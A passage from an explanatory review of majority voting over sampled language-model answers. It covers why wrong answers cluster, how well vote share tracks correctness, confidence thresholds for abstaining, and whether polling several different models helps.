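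The new correct answers were mostly too rare to win. When the correct answer appeared once among the 16 samples, it won the weighted vote 4.9% of the time. This rose to 13.5% when it appeared twice and 75.6% when it appeared three or more times. Overall, an ordinary majority vote was correct on 33.6% of problems. The correct answer appeared but lost on another 35%, and was missing from the samples on the remaining 31%.

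### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Coverage counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, which makes the loss from voting look larger than it is. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked problems that Minerva answered correctly in exactly one sample but got wrong by vote. They estimated that about 30% of these correct answers came from faulty reasoning. After removing such cases, they estimated that coverage was still above 68%, at least 25 points higher than voting accuracy.

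On easier problems, rare correct answers more often come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K and found more than 90% of them sound. Fifteen of the chains came from problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, and 11 of those 15 were sound. Three of the other four came from a problem whose answer key was wrong.

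The results for hard geometry look much worse. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check one derivation of the correct answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged only 12 to be supported by the given facts. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, although about 12% of the rejections concerned details of the figure that the text left open. Many of the correct answers in these samples were probably lucky, so a vote that discarded them lost less than the coverage figure suggests.

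### When the correct answer is usually missing

In some systems, selection accounts for only a small part of the error. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision model for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The system flips, rotates and recolours each puzzle to make 510 versions, solves them all, reverses the changes in the answers and counts identical grids. It submits the two most common grids because the benchmark allows two attempts.

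The correct grid ranked in the top two on 67.8% of the 400 tasks, ranked lower on 8.5%, and was absent on 23.8%, so a perfect selection rule would have fixed only about a quarter of the errors. Selection looks somewhat better here than in the other studies because two attempts are allowed, and a correct grid ranked second still counts as a success.

The table compares the studies, with percentages rounded. The competition maths row comes from Hariri and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen3 reasoning model.

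| Source | Model and questions | Samples | Vote correct | Correct answer appeared but lost | Correct answer never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Self-Consistency Backfires* | Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| *When Self-Consistency Backfires* | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 37% | 57% | 7% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 43% | 12% |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B, MATH | 256 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
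| Yue and Qu | Qwen2.5-7B, hard geometry | 16 | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| Hariri and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, competition maths | 80 | 78% | 13% | 8% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | TraceViT, ARC-AGI-1 (two attempts) | 510 versions | 68% | 9% | 24% |

In the table, correct answers are found and then outvoted most often on the multiple-choice tests and least often on the grid puzzles. The answer format probably explains part of this pattern, because guessing correctly by chance is easy with four options and nearly impossible with a grid of up to 900 cells in ten colours. The table cannot isolate a cause, though, because the models, questions and sample counts also differ.

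### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Tests of larger commercial models in 2026 mostly used votes among three or five sampled answers, and the voting changed little.

Voting made almost no difference for some models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave several models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got about 98% or 99% right with a single response, and voting over five responses did not meaningfully change their scores. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of 30 decisions when the prompt was fixed. Voting over three responses raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 0.4 points on those decisions, but lowered it by 0.6 points on 93 others when the prompts varied.

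Other tests had more errors to correct, but the models often repeated them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on agents, which work through a task in several steps. Voting over three runs raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.6% to 80.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.2% to 72.3%. In 61% of Claude's errors, the runs gave the same wrong answer, so the vote had no correct answer to discard. Bahuguna cites a similar result by Zhang and colleagues, who reworded finance questions for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They reported that in nearly half of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every rewording.

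Voting can also lower overall accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, while a single plain call scored 78.5%. The runs tended to make the same mistake about a scene, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

Three or five responses are too few to reveal many rare correct answers, so these tests cannot show how often a correct answer would appear among dozens of samples from a frontier model and be outvoted. The closest evidence comes from open reasoning models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three of them on competition maths with 16 samples per question. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43% of the time.

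## Why do a model's wrong answers agree with each other?

A model's wrong answers to a question agree when it gives much of its probability to one wrong answer. Experiments show that the causes can include false statements repeated in the training text, a tempting shortcut, the position of the right answer in the prompt, and writing out a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of correct solutions a model produces, but the claim that it also makes wrong answers agree is still mostly conjecture.

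### The collision index

Althoubi measures how concentrated the errors are with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The denominator is the number of ordered pairs of wrong samples, and the numerator is the number of those pairs that match. Suppose the correct answer is 25 and eight samples give 25, 25, 24, 24, 24, 30, 30 and 18. Six are wrong, so there are $6 \times 5 = 30$ pairs. The three 24s make six matching pairs, the two 30s make two, and the 18 makes none. The index is $8/30$, or about 0.27, and the vote returns 24. If the six wrong answers had all differed, the index would be 0 and the correct answer would have won with two votes. If all six had been 24, the index would be 1.

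The index can only be computed for questions with at least two wrong samples, so a benchmark's figure is an average over those questions. It also depends on the answer format. A four-option question has only three wrong options, so two wrong answers would match a third of the time even if errors were spread evenly.

Because the samples are independent, agreement among wrong ones should come from a stable preference for some wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement this preference explains in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question from some of its runs, simulated votes by drawing answers independently at those rates, and compared the results with a held-out run. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong votes on the science questions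 of GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on the competition maths of AIME. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

The remainder for GPT-4.1 may be due to differences between runs, since its data came from a public collection that did not record the sampling settings. The analysis also does not explain why a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than others.

### Falsehoods in the training text

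Language models first learn by predicting existing text, a stage called pre-training. If most people who write about a question make the same mistake, a model that repeats the mistake predicts the text well. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such errors "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they imitate their training text more closely.

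TruthfulQA tested models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3. It did not measure whether repeated samples agreed, and it could not prove that the training text caused the errors, because nobody varied that text.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four small Qwen2.5 models on passages about 52 simple facts and varied the share of passages that were false. Each fact had one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The passages imitated news, encyclopedias, forums and social media. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Unclear responses stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so repetition mostly moved probability from the correct answer to one specific wrong answer.

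This is good evidence that repeated falsehoods can produce a concentrated error. But the extra training text consisted only of these facts, while a natural misconception is mixed in with a vast amount of other text. It is reasonable to assume the same process works there, though the experiment does not test it.

More pre-training does not reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contains obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the model then judges common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that tracks only what sounds true does badly. During training, the model switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true, rather than improving steadily.

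### Tempting shortcuts

Some questions make a particular mistake easy. In Wang and colleagues' bike-trip problem, for example, forgetting the second stop always gives 40, whereas random arithmetic slips give varying answers.

In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested shortcuts in counting with a benchmark of 1,586 images, each paired with a question about how many objects it shows. Before testing, annotators recorded the wrong counts, called decoys, that each scene might suggest. One image shows six bottles in packaging with the number 24 printed on it, so 24 is a decoy. Another decoy is the total from counting both the objects in front of a mirror and their reflections.

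All six frontier models except GPT-6 Astra gave a decoy more often than the correct count. The table gives the percentage of each kind of response, rounded and averaged over three runs.

| Model | Correct count | Decoy | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 40 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32 | 37 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 28 | 51 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
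| Kimi K3 | 17 | 55 | 28 |

These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary images, because the benchmark kept an image only if three earlier frontier models all miscounted it and at least one of them gave a decoy. The rates are also averages over images, so they do not show how many images would produce a wrong majority in a large vote.

Changing the prompt provided evidence that the shortcuts caused the errors. For each image, the researchers added a hint about the relevant trap, such as an instruction to ignore printed numbers, without revealing the answer. GPT-6 Astra's decoy rate fell from 40% to 17%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 65%. A general instruction to count carefully reduced the decoy rate only to 36%. Across the six models, the specific hints removed 43% to 66% of the decoy answers.

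Errors were more concentrated for some types of trap than for others. For five of the seven types, including printed numbers and reflections, between 61% and 81% of errors matched a decoy. In crowded scenes, which can lead a model to estimate, only 21.5% did. Ordinary miscounts can vary more, so they are easier to outvote.

The Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters made fewer errors than the one with 4 billion, but more of its errors matched. Decoys rose from 44% of responses in the smaller model to 51% in the larger, while other wrong answers fell from 42% to 30%. The larger model seems to have made fewer random mistakes without getting better at avoiding the decoys.

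### Preferences for a position

Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions may also agree because the model tends to pick an option for its place in the list. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

Models also often use information from some parts of a long prompt better than from others. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, gave models real search queries with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt and drew eight samples each time.

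The models answered questions best when the document containing the answer was at the beginning or end. When they had to name that document instead, their accuracy fell steadily the later it appeared. With 30 documents and the answer in the last one, all eight samples were wrong on nearly 60% of questions. Only the document's position changed, so position caused much of the difference.

Byerly and Khashabi report that the samples often converged on the same part of the prompt. In one case, seven of eight took their answer from the first document when the correct one was at the end. They attribute this to correlated errors, though here too the common source is a skewed answer distribution.

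In these position tests, GPT-4o chose the best of the eight samples, so they were not strictly majority votes. The researchers used ordinary majority voting on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Voting did not significantly outperform greedy decoding for any of the eight models, and it did significantly worse for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Some of the loss may come from the sampling temperature of 1.0, which can make individual answers less accurate. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

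Changing the prompt or the number of samples did not remove the effect. Putting the question before the documents, after them or in both places changed overall accuracy, but models still struggled to find documents late in a long prompt. Going from eight samples to 16 improved question answering by less than one percentage point and made document retrieval worse.

### Writing out the reasoning

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, make fewer errors than other models, but their errors might be more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model cannot settle this, because the two usually differ in size and training too. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

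The experiment tested eight configurations: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Each configuration answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. Half of them came from the Qwen3 comparison.

The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133.

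| Benchmark | Answer format | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | Open | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | Open | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

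If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would point this way about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because they involve only two models. Four of the ten differences could plausibly be zero, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single difference.

The two modes also fail on different questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 questions with reasoning off, but to only 25 with it on. Those 25 might be questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Nine comparisons had enough questions left, and in all nine the index was higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.124.

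Reasoning also reduced the number of different answers on the open-ended questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. On the multiple-choice tests, both modes produced every option, but with reasoning on, more of the wrong answers were the same option. A fixed preference for certain letters would not explain this difference, because the weights and options were the same in both modes.

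The experiment shows that writing out the reasoning concentrates errors in these models, but it doesn't explain why. A long chain of reasoning may let the model correct random slips, so that more of the remaining errors come from misunderstanding the question. That would resemble the pattern in the larger Qwen3.5 model on counting questions, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Why the cost to voting was small

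Althoubi found that the more concentrated errors did little overall harm to voting, although they should make it less useful. This is because reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer questions where voting could select a wrong answer. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, because the spread of wrong answers matters most there. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The count includes questions with no correct sample, where voting could not select the right answer.

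On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of one gave models with and without reasoning about a quarter of the improvement still available to them. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the models without reasoning and 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which had less room to improve because they were already right about 96% of the time. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models gained 16% of the available improvement and the others 9%.

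Concentrated errors may still hurt the vote on questions where a correct answer is present but outnumbered. When at least one sample was correct but fewer than half were, the vote selected the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The lower rate for reasoning models would fit that explanation, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

Giving more weight to confident samples did not help. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain majority voting on all eight configurations and five benchmarks, making 280 comparisons. Six methods each used one signal, such as the probability of the answer or the length of the output, and the seventh combined all six. About 14 comparisons should look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. Only five did, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

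The weighted votes agreed with the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The same signal could also have opposite meanings. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer indicated a correct answer with reasoning off, but a wrong one with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the probability may mainly reflect how strongly the preceding reasoning already favored an answer. The tests did not cover methods that discard some samples before voting.

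### Reinforcement learning and narrower outputs

Switching reasoning on and off does not show what training does, because both modes use the same trained weights. Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Only solutions the model tries can earn a reward, so common solutions tend to become more common and rare ones can disappear.

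Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could count how many of them the model found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on 150 puzzles, with 320 attempts at each.

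Between steps 50 and 275 of training, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Most of the loss happened at the first step of the calculation. The trained model had mostly stopped starting certain types of solution, though it could still finish many of them. When the researchers supplied the first number and operator for such a type, the model's success rate for that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

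Similar narrowing appears in maths problems written in ordinary language. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points partway through correct solutions and grouped the continuations by meaning. After the training, there were fewer groups, and the largest group's share of continuations was 3.3 percentage points higher for Qwen3-8B and 7.0 points higher for Gemma-3-12B. But in a separate test on four models, those trained with reinforcement learning recovered better from an irrelevant step inserted into their reasoning.

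Both studies measured variety among correct solutions or continuations of them. A model that uses fewer methods to reach the right answer does not necessarily repeat the same wrong answer. If the remaining methods are more reliable, majority voting may even become more accurate.

The training also does not always reduce the number of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training. Its coverage of GSM8K with 256 samples rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and its accuracy with one sample rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. But in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that coverage with 256 samples fell below its starting level after about 300 training steps, even as single-sample accuracy rose.

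Nguyen and colleagues also found that learning to solve some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. If the model almost never samples a correct solution to a problem, it gets no reward to counteract this drop. They argue that the training then reinforces the model's most likely response, even if it is wrong. This would concentrate errors on the same answer, but a fall in coverage alone does not prove it, since the wrong answers could still be scattered.

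A more direct test is to count how often samples agree on a wrong answer after different kinds of training. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) does this for self-distillation, another method, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The researchers drew 16 solutions to each problem and counted a "false consensus" when at least 75% agreed on a wrong answer. Even among problems whose most common answer was wrong, the rate of false consensus still depended on the training objective.

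## How much does a large majority say about correctness?

An answer that nine out of ten samples give is usually more likely to be right than one that only four out of ten give. How much more likely depends on how often the samples agree just as strongly on a wrong answer. On maths problems, strong agreement on a wrong answer can be rare enough for the vote share to serve as a rough estimate of the probability that the answer is right. On hard multiple-choice science questions, even an answer with a large majority may be right only about half the time.

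### Vote share as evidence

Let $E$ stand for strong agreement, for example a vote share of at least 80%. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the winning answer is right once $E$ has occurred:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of strong agreement if the answer is right divided by the chance if it is wrong. Suppose winning answers are right 70% of the time, so the odds start at 7 to 3. If strong agreement occurs on 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 9. The odds become 63 to 3, a probability of about 95%. If strong agreement instead occurs on 70% of wrong answers, the ratio is only about 1.3, and the probability rises from 70% to just 75%.

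In the second case, weak agreement occurs on 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it lowers the probability that the answer is right from 0.70 to 0.44. Weak agreement is therefore a useful warning even from a model whose strong agreement adds little confidence.

Agreement among a model's samples is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among independent witnesses. If ten independent witnesses were each right 70% of the time and all chose the same one of two options, even starting odds would become about 4,800 to 1 in favor of that option. The same calculation works for samples only if the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question. A model that averages 70% may be right almost always on some questions and almost never on others, where ten matching wrong samples are routine.

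### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. The error was self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Two answers had the same meaning if a separate language model judged that each implied the other.

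The researchers counted both kinds of error for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science exam questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so unanimous wrong answers made up a larger share of their errors. A unanimous answer from a larger model may still be more reliable, because larger models also give more unanimous right answers.

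Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. One method, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If group $g$ holds a share $p_g$ of the samples, the entropy is $-\sum_g p_g \log p_g$. It is zero when all the samples mean the same thing and grows as they spread out.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

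| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, combined with a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores are partly due to how self-consistent errors are defined. If every wrong answer in a test is unanimous, any right answer whose samples vary will look more suspect than the wrong ones.

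The other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because they don't compare samples. The classifier did best among the methods that used only the original model, but it needs training on answers already marked right or wrong.

Another model may not share the error. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the error on only 9.6%. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have been right, given a different wrong answer, or varied between samples.

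### Weak evidence on hard science questions

Agreement short of unanimity can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course had collected from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME. The rank correlation between the winning answer's vote share and its correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

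GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, had the weakest correlation on GPQA. The winning answer received at least 80% of the vote in 77% of its results, and was wrong in 48% of those (95% confidence interval 40–56%). The likelihood ratios shown here are calculated from Ding's figures for GPQA and count a vote share of at least 80% as strong agreement.

| Model | Winning answer right overall | Strong agreement when right | Strong agreement when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Right when agreement is strong |
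|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 63% | 42% | 1.5 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 69% | 48% | 1.4 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 58% | 73% | 39% | 1.9 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 83% | 71% | 1.2 | 52% |

For GPT-4.1, strong agreement raised the probability of a right answer by only about four percentage points. This resembles the earlier example in which 70% of wrong answers had strong agreement. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found a similar weakness in two smaller models on the same benchmark.

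Repeating the whole experiment did not always expose the errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed strongly on a wrong answer for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts.

Changing the order of the options had more effect. In a separate test on 48 questions, Ding sampled each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The same answer text won in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Some large majorities therefore depended on where an answer appeared in the list.

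The effect on accuracy is less certain. The fall from 50% to 29% mentioned earlier was for GPT-4.1-mini, while GPT-4.1 fell only from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, the confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini overlap. The correct answers were also spread evenly over the four letters in the original order, so it isn't obvious why a preference for certain letters would make the shuffled versions harder.

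The main dataset has other weaknesses. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which would make some correct majorities look like confident errors. Ding also chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier results. In a smaller rerun with known model versions, GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than GPT-4.1-mini's, with average vote shares of 89% and 82%, although both models were right 48% of the time. The rerun was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was weaker evidence of correctness.

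The GPT-4.1 models also had no special training in reasoning. Ding tried three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with only ten samples each. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Agreement therefore seems to be much more reliable for some models than for others, and the largest model's majorities are not necessarily the most reliable.

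### Where vote share is a good guide

Vote share is well calibrated if answers that get 70% of the votes are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other shares. Calibration error is the average gap between vote share and accuracy, so an error of 0.05 means they differ by five percentage points on average.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measured how closely agreement among samples matched accuracy for nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. They took one answer to each question and counted how many of 100 further samples agreed with it, which differs slightly from the winning answer's vote share. The calibration error averaged 0.037 on maths and 0.144 on general and scientific questions. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer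 Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) used ordinary vote shares over ten samples and found calibration errors of 0.076 on MATH and 0.044 on TriviaQA.

Calibration error can be low even when agreement doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model's samples always agree and are right 95% of the time, its error is only 0.05, even though its wrong answers have as much agreement as its right ones. Zollo and colleagues also measured the separation directly. Averaged over all their tests, a random right answer had more agreement than a random wrong one about 84% of the time. The same measure was 66% for token probabilities and 64% for the confidence that the models stated in words.

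Zhang and colleagues calculated this measure from Ding's records and got 61% to 85%, depending on the model and benchmark. The studies' results therefore differ partly because of subject matter. For every model and prompt in Ding's data, agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME, where wrong answers can scatter more widely, than on GPQA. *DirEAG* (2026) likewise found that agreement was a strong way to rank answers to maths problems.

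There is also a theoretical reason to expect calibration in base models, which have only had pre-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that gives its leading answer a 70% probability on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model would predict its training text better if it moved some probability away from those answers, so pre-training should make this correction if it is easy to learn. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, which is more plausible for a capital city than for the result of a long calculation. Part of this argument remains a conjecture.

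The experiments largely supported it. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family, a version trained only to imitate good responses stayed better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between responses.

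Chain of thought worsened the calibration of base models by making agreement understate accuracy. On GSM8K, the winning answer was almost always right but often had a modest vote share. Reasoning may instead improve calibration in models that start out overconfident. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about images, with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. Some calibration errors remained large, including one that fell only from 0.75 to 0.54. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers agree more, but calibration can still improve because right answers also become more common.

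The theory predicts that vote shares will match how often an answer is correct in data like the training text, so a large majority can still be wrong when that text repeats a misconception.

### Returning no answer when agreement is weak

A system can act on vote share by returning the winning answer only if its share reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstaining. Suppose it votes on 100 questions with these results:

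| Vote share | Winning answer right | Winning answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 60 | 10 |
| Below 80% | 10 | 20 |

Without a threshold, the system answers all 100 questions and gets 70% right. With a threshold of 80%, it answers 70 questions and gets 60 of them right, or 86%. It withholds 20 wrong answers, but also 10 right ones. If 25 of the 30 wrong answers had strong majorities, the system would return 85 answers and 71% of them would be right, barely more than the 70% without a threshold.

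In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) had 50 copies of Llama-3-70B answer multiplication problems without showing any working. Raising the voting threshold increased the share of returned answers that were right from 61% to 88%. On problems with several arithmetic operations, the share rose from 48% to 65%.

The method also worked on medical records, when Llama-3-8B extracted facts from 500 reports on heart patients. The share of returned answers that were right rose from 70% to 93% for the severity of a leaking mitral valve, and from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, which the model already extracted well. In both cases the system answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, which may be worthwhile when a person can handle the rest.

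Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that raising the threshold cannot increase the proportion of all questions answered correctly, because any winner that passes a strict threshold would also pass a lenient one. Raising it helps only by withholding answers that are wrong more often than the rest.

The researchers distinguish questions on which a model's answers scatter from those on which it favours one wrong answer. An agreement threshold withholds most scattered answers, but a strongly favoured wrong answer can pass even the strictest rule, which requires every sample to agree. The table shows how often an answer passes that rule, given its probability in a single sample.

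| Probability of the answer | All 10 samples agree on it | All 50 samples agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

If a model has a 95% chance of giving a particular answer in each sample, requiring 50 matching samples instead of 10 will usually block that answer, whether it is right or wrong. No threshold on vote share can separate a right answer from a wrong one that the model gives equally often.

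## Does polling several different models help?

As you take more samples from one model, the vote settles on that model's most probable answer. Adding a second model changes the distribution the answers are drawn from. If each model supplies half the votes, the winner of a large vote is the answer with the highest average probability across the two models.

Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and their most common wrong answer 45% of the time. A large vote among samples from either model alone would select the wrong answer, but that wrong answer differs between the two models.

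| | Correct answer | Wrong answer X | Wrong answer Y | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% | 0% | 15% |
| Model B | 40% | 0% | 45% | 15% |
| A and B pooled | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 15% |

The pooled vote is right because the wrong votes are split between two answers. If model B also favoured X, the pooled vote would still return X. Adding a second model can also make the result worse. Suppose A gives the correct answer 55% of the time and X 30%, while B gives the correct answer 20% of the time and X 60%. The pooled shares are then 37.5% for the correct answer and 45% for X, so the pair gets a question wrong that A alone would have got right.

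### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics measures how much independent information a panel contains. Score each voter 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the scores of $n$ voters all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. For independent voters it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel's average is therefore as precise as the average of this many independent voters:

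$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. Adding similar judges would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$ (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026), which is about 2.6 here.

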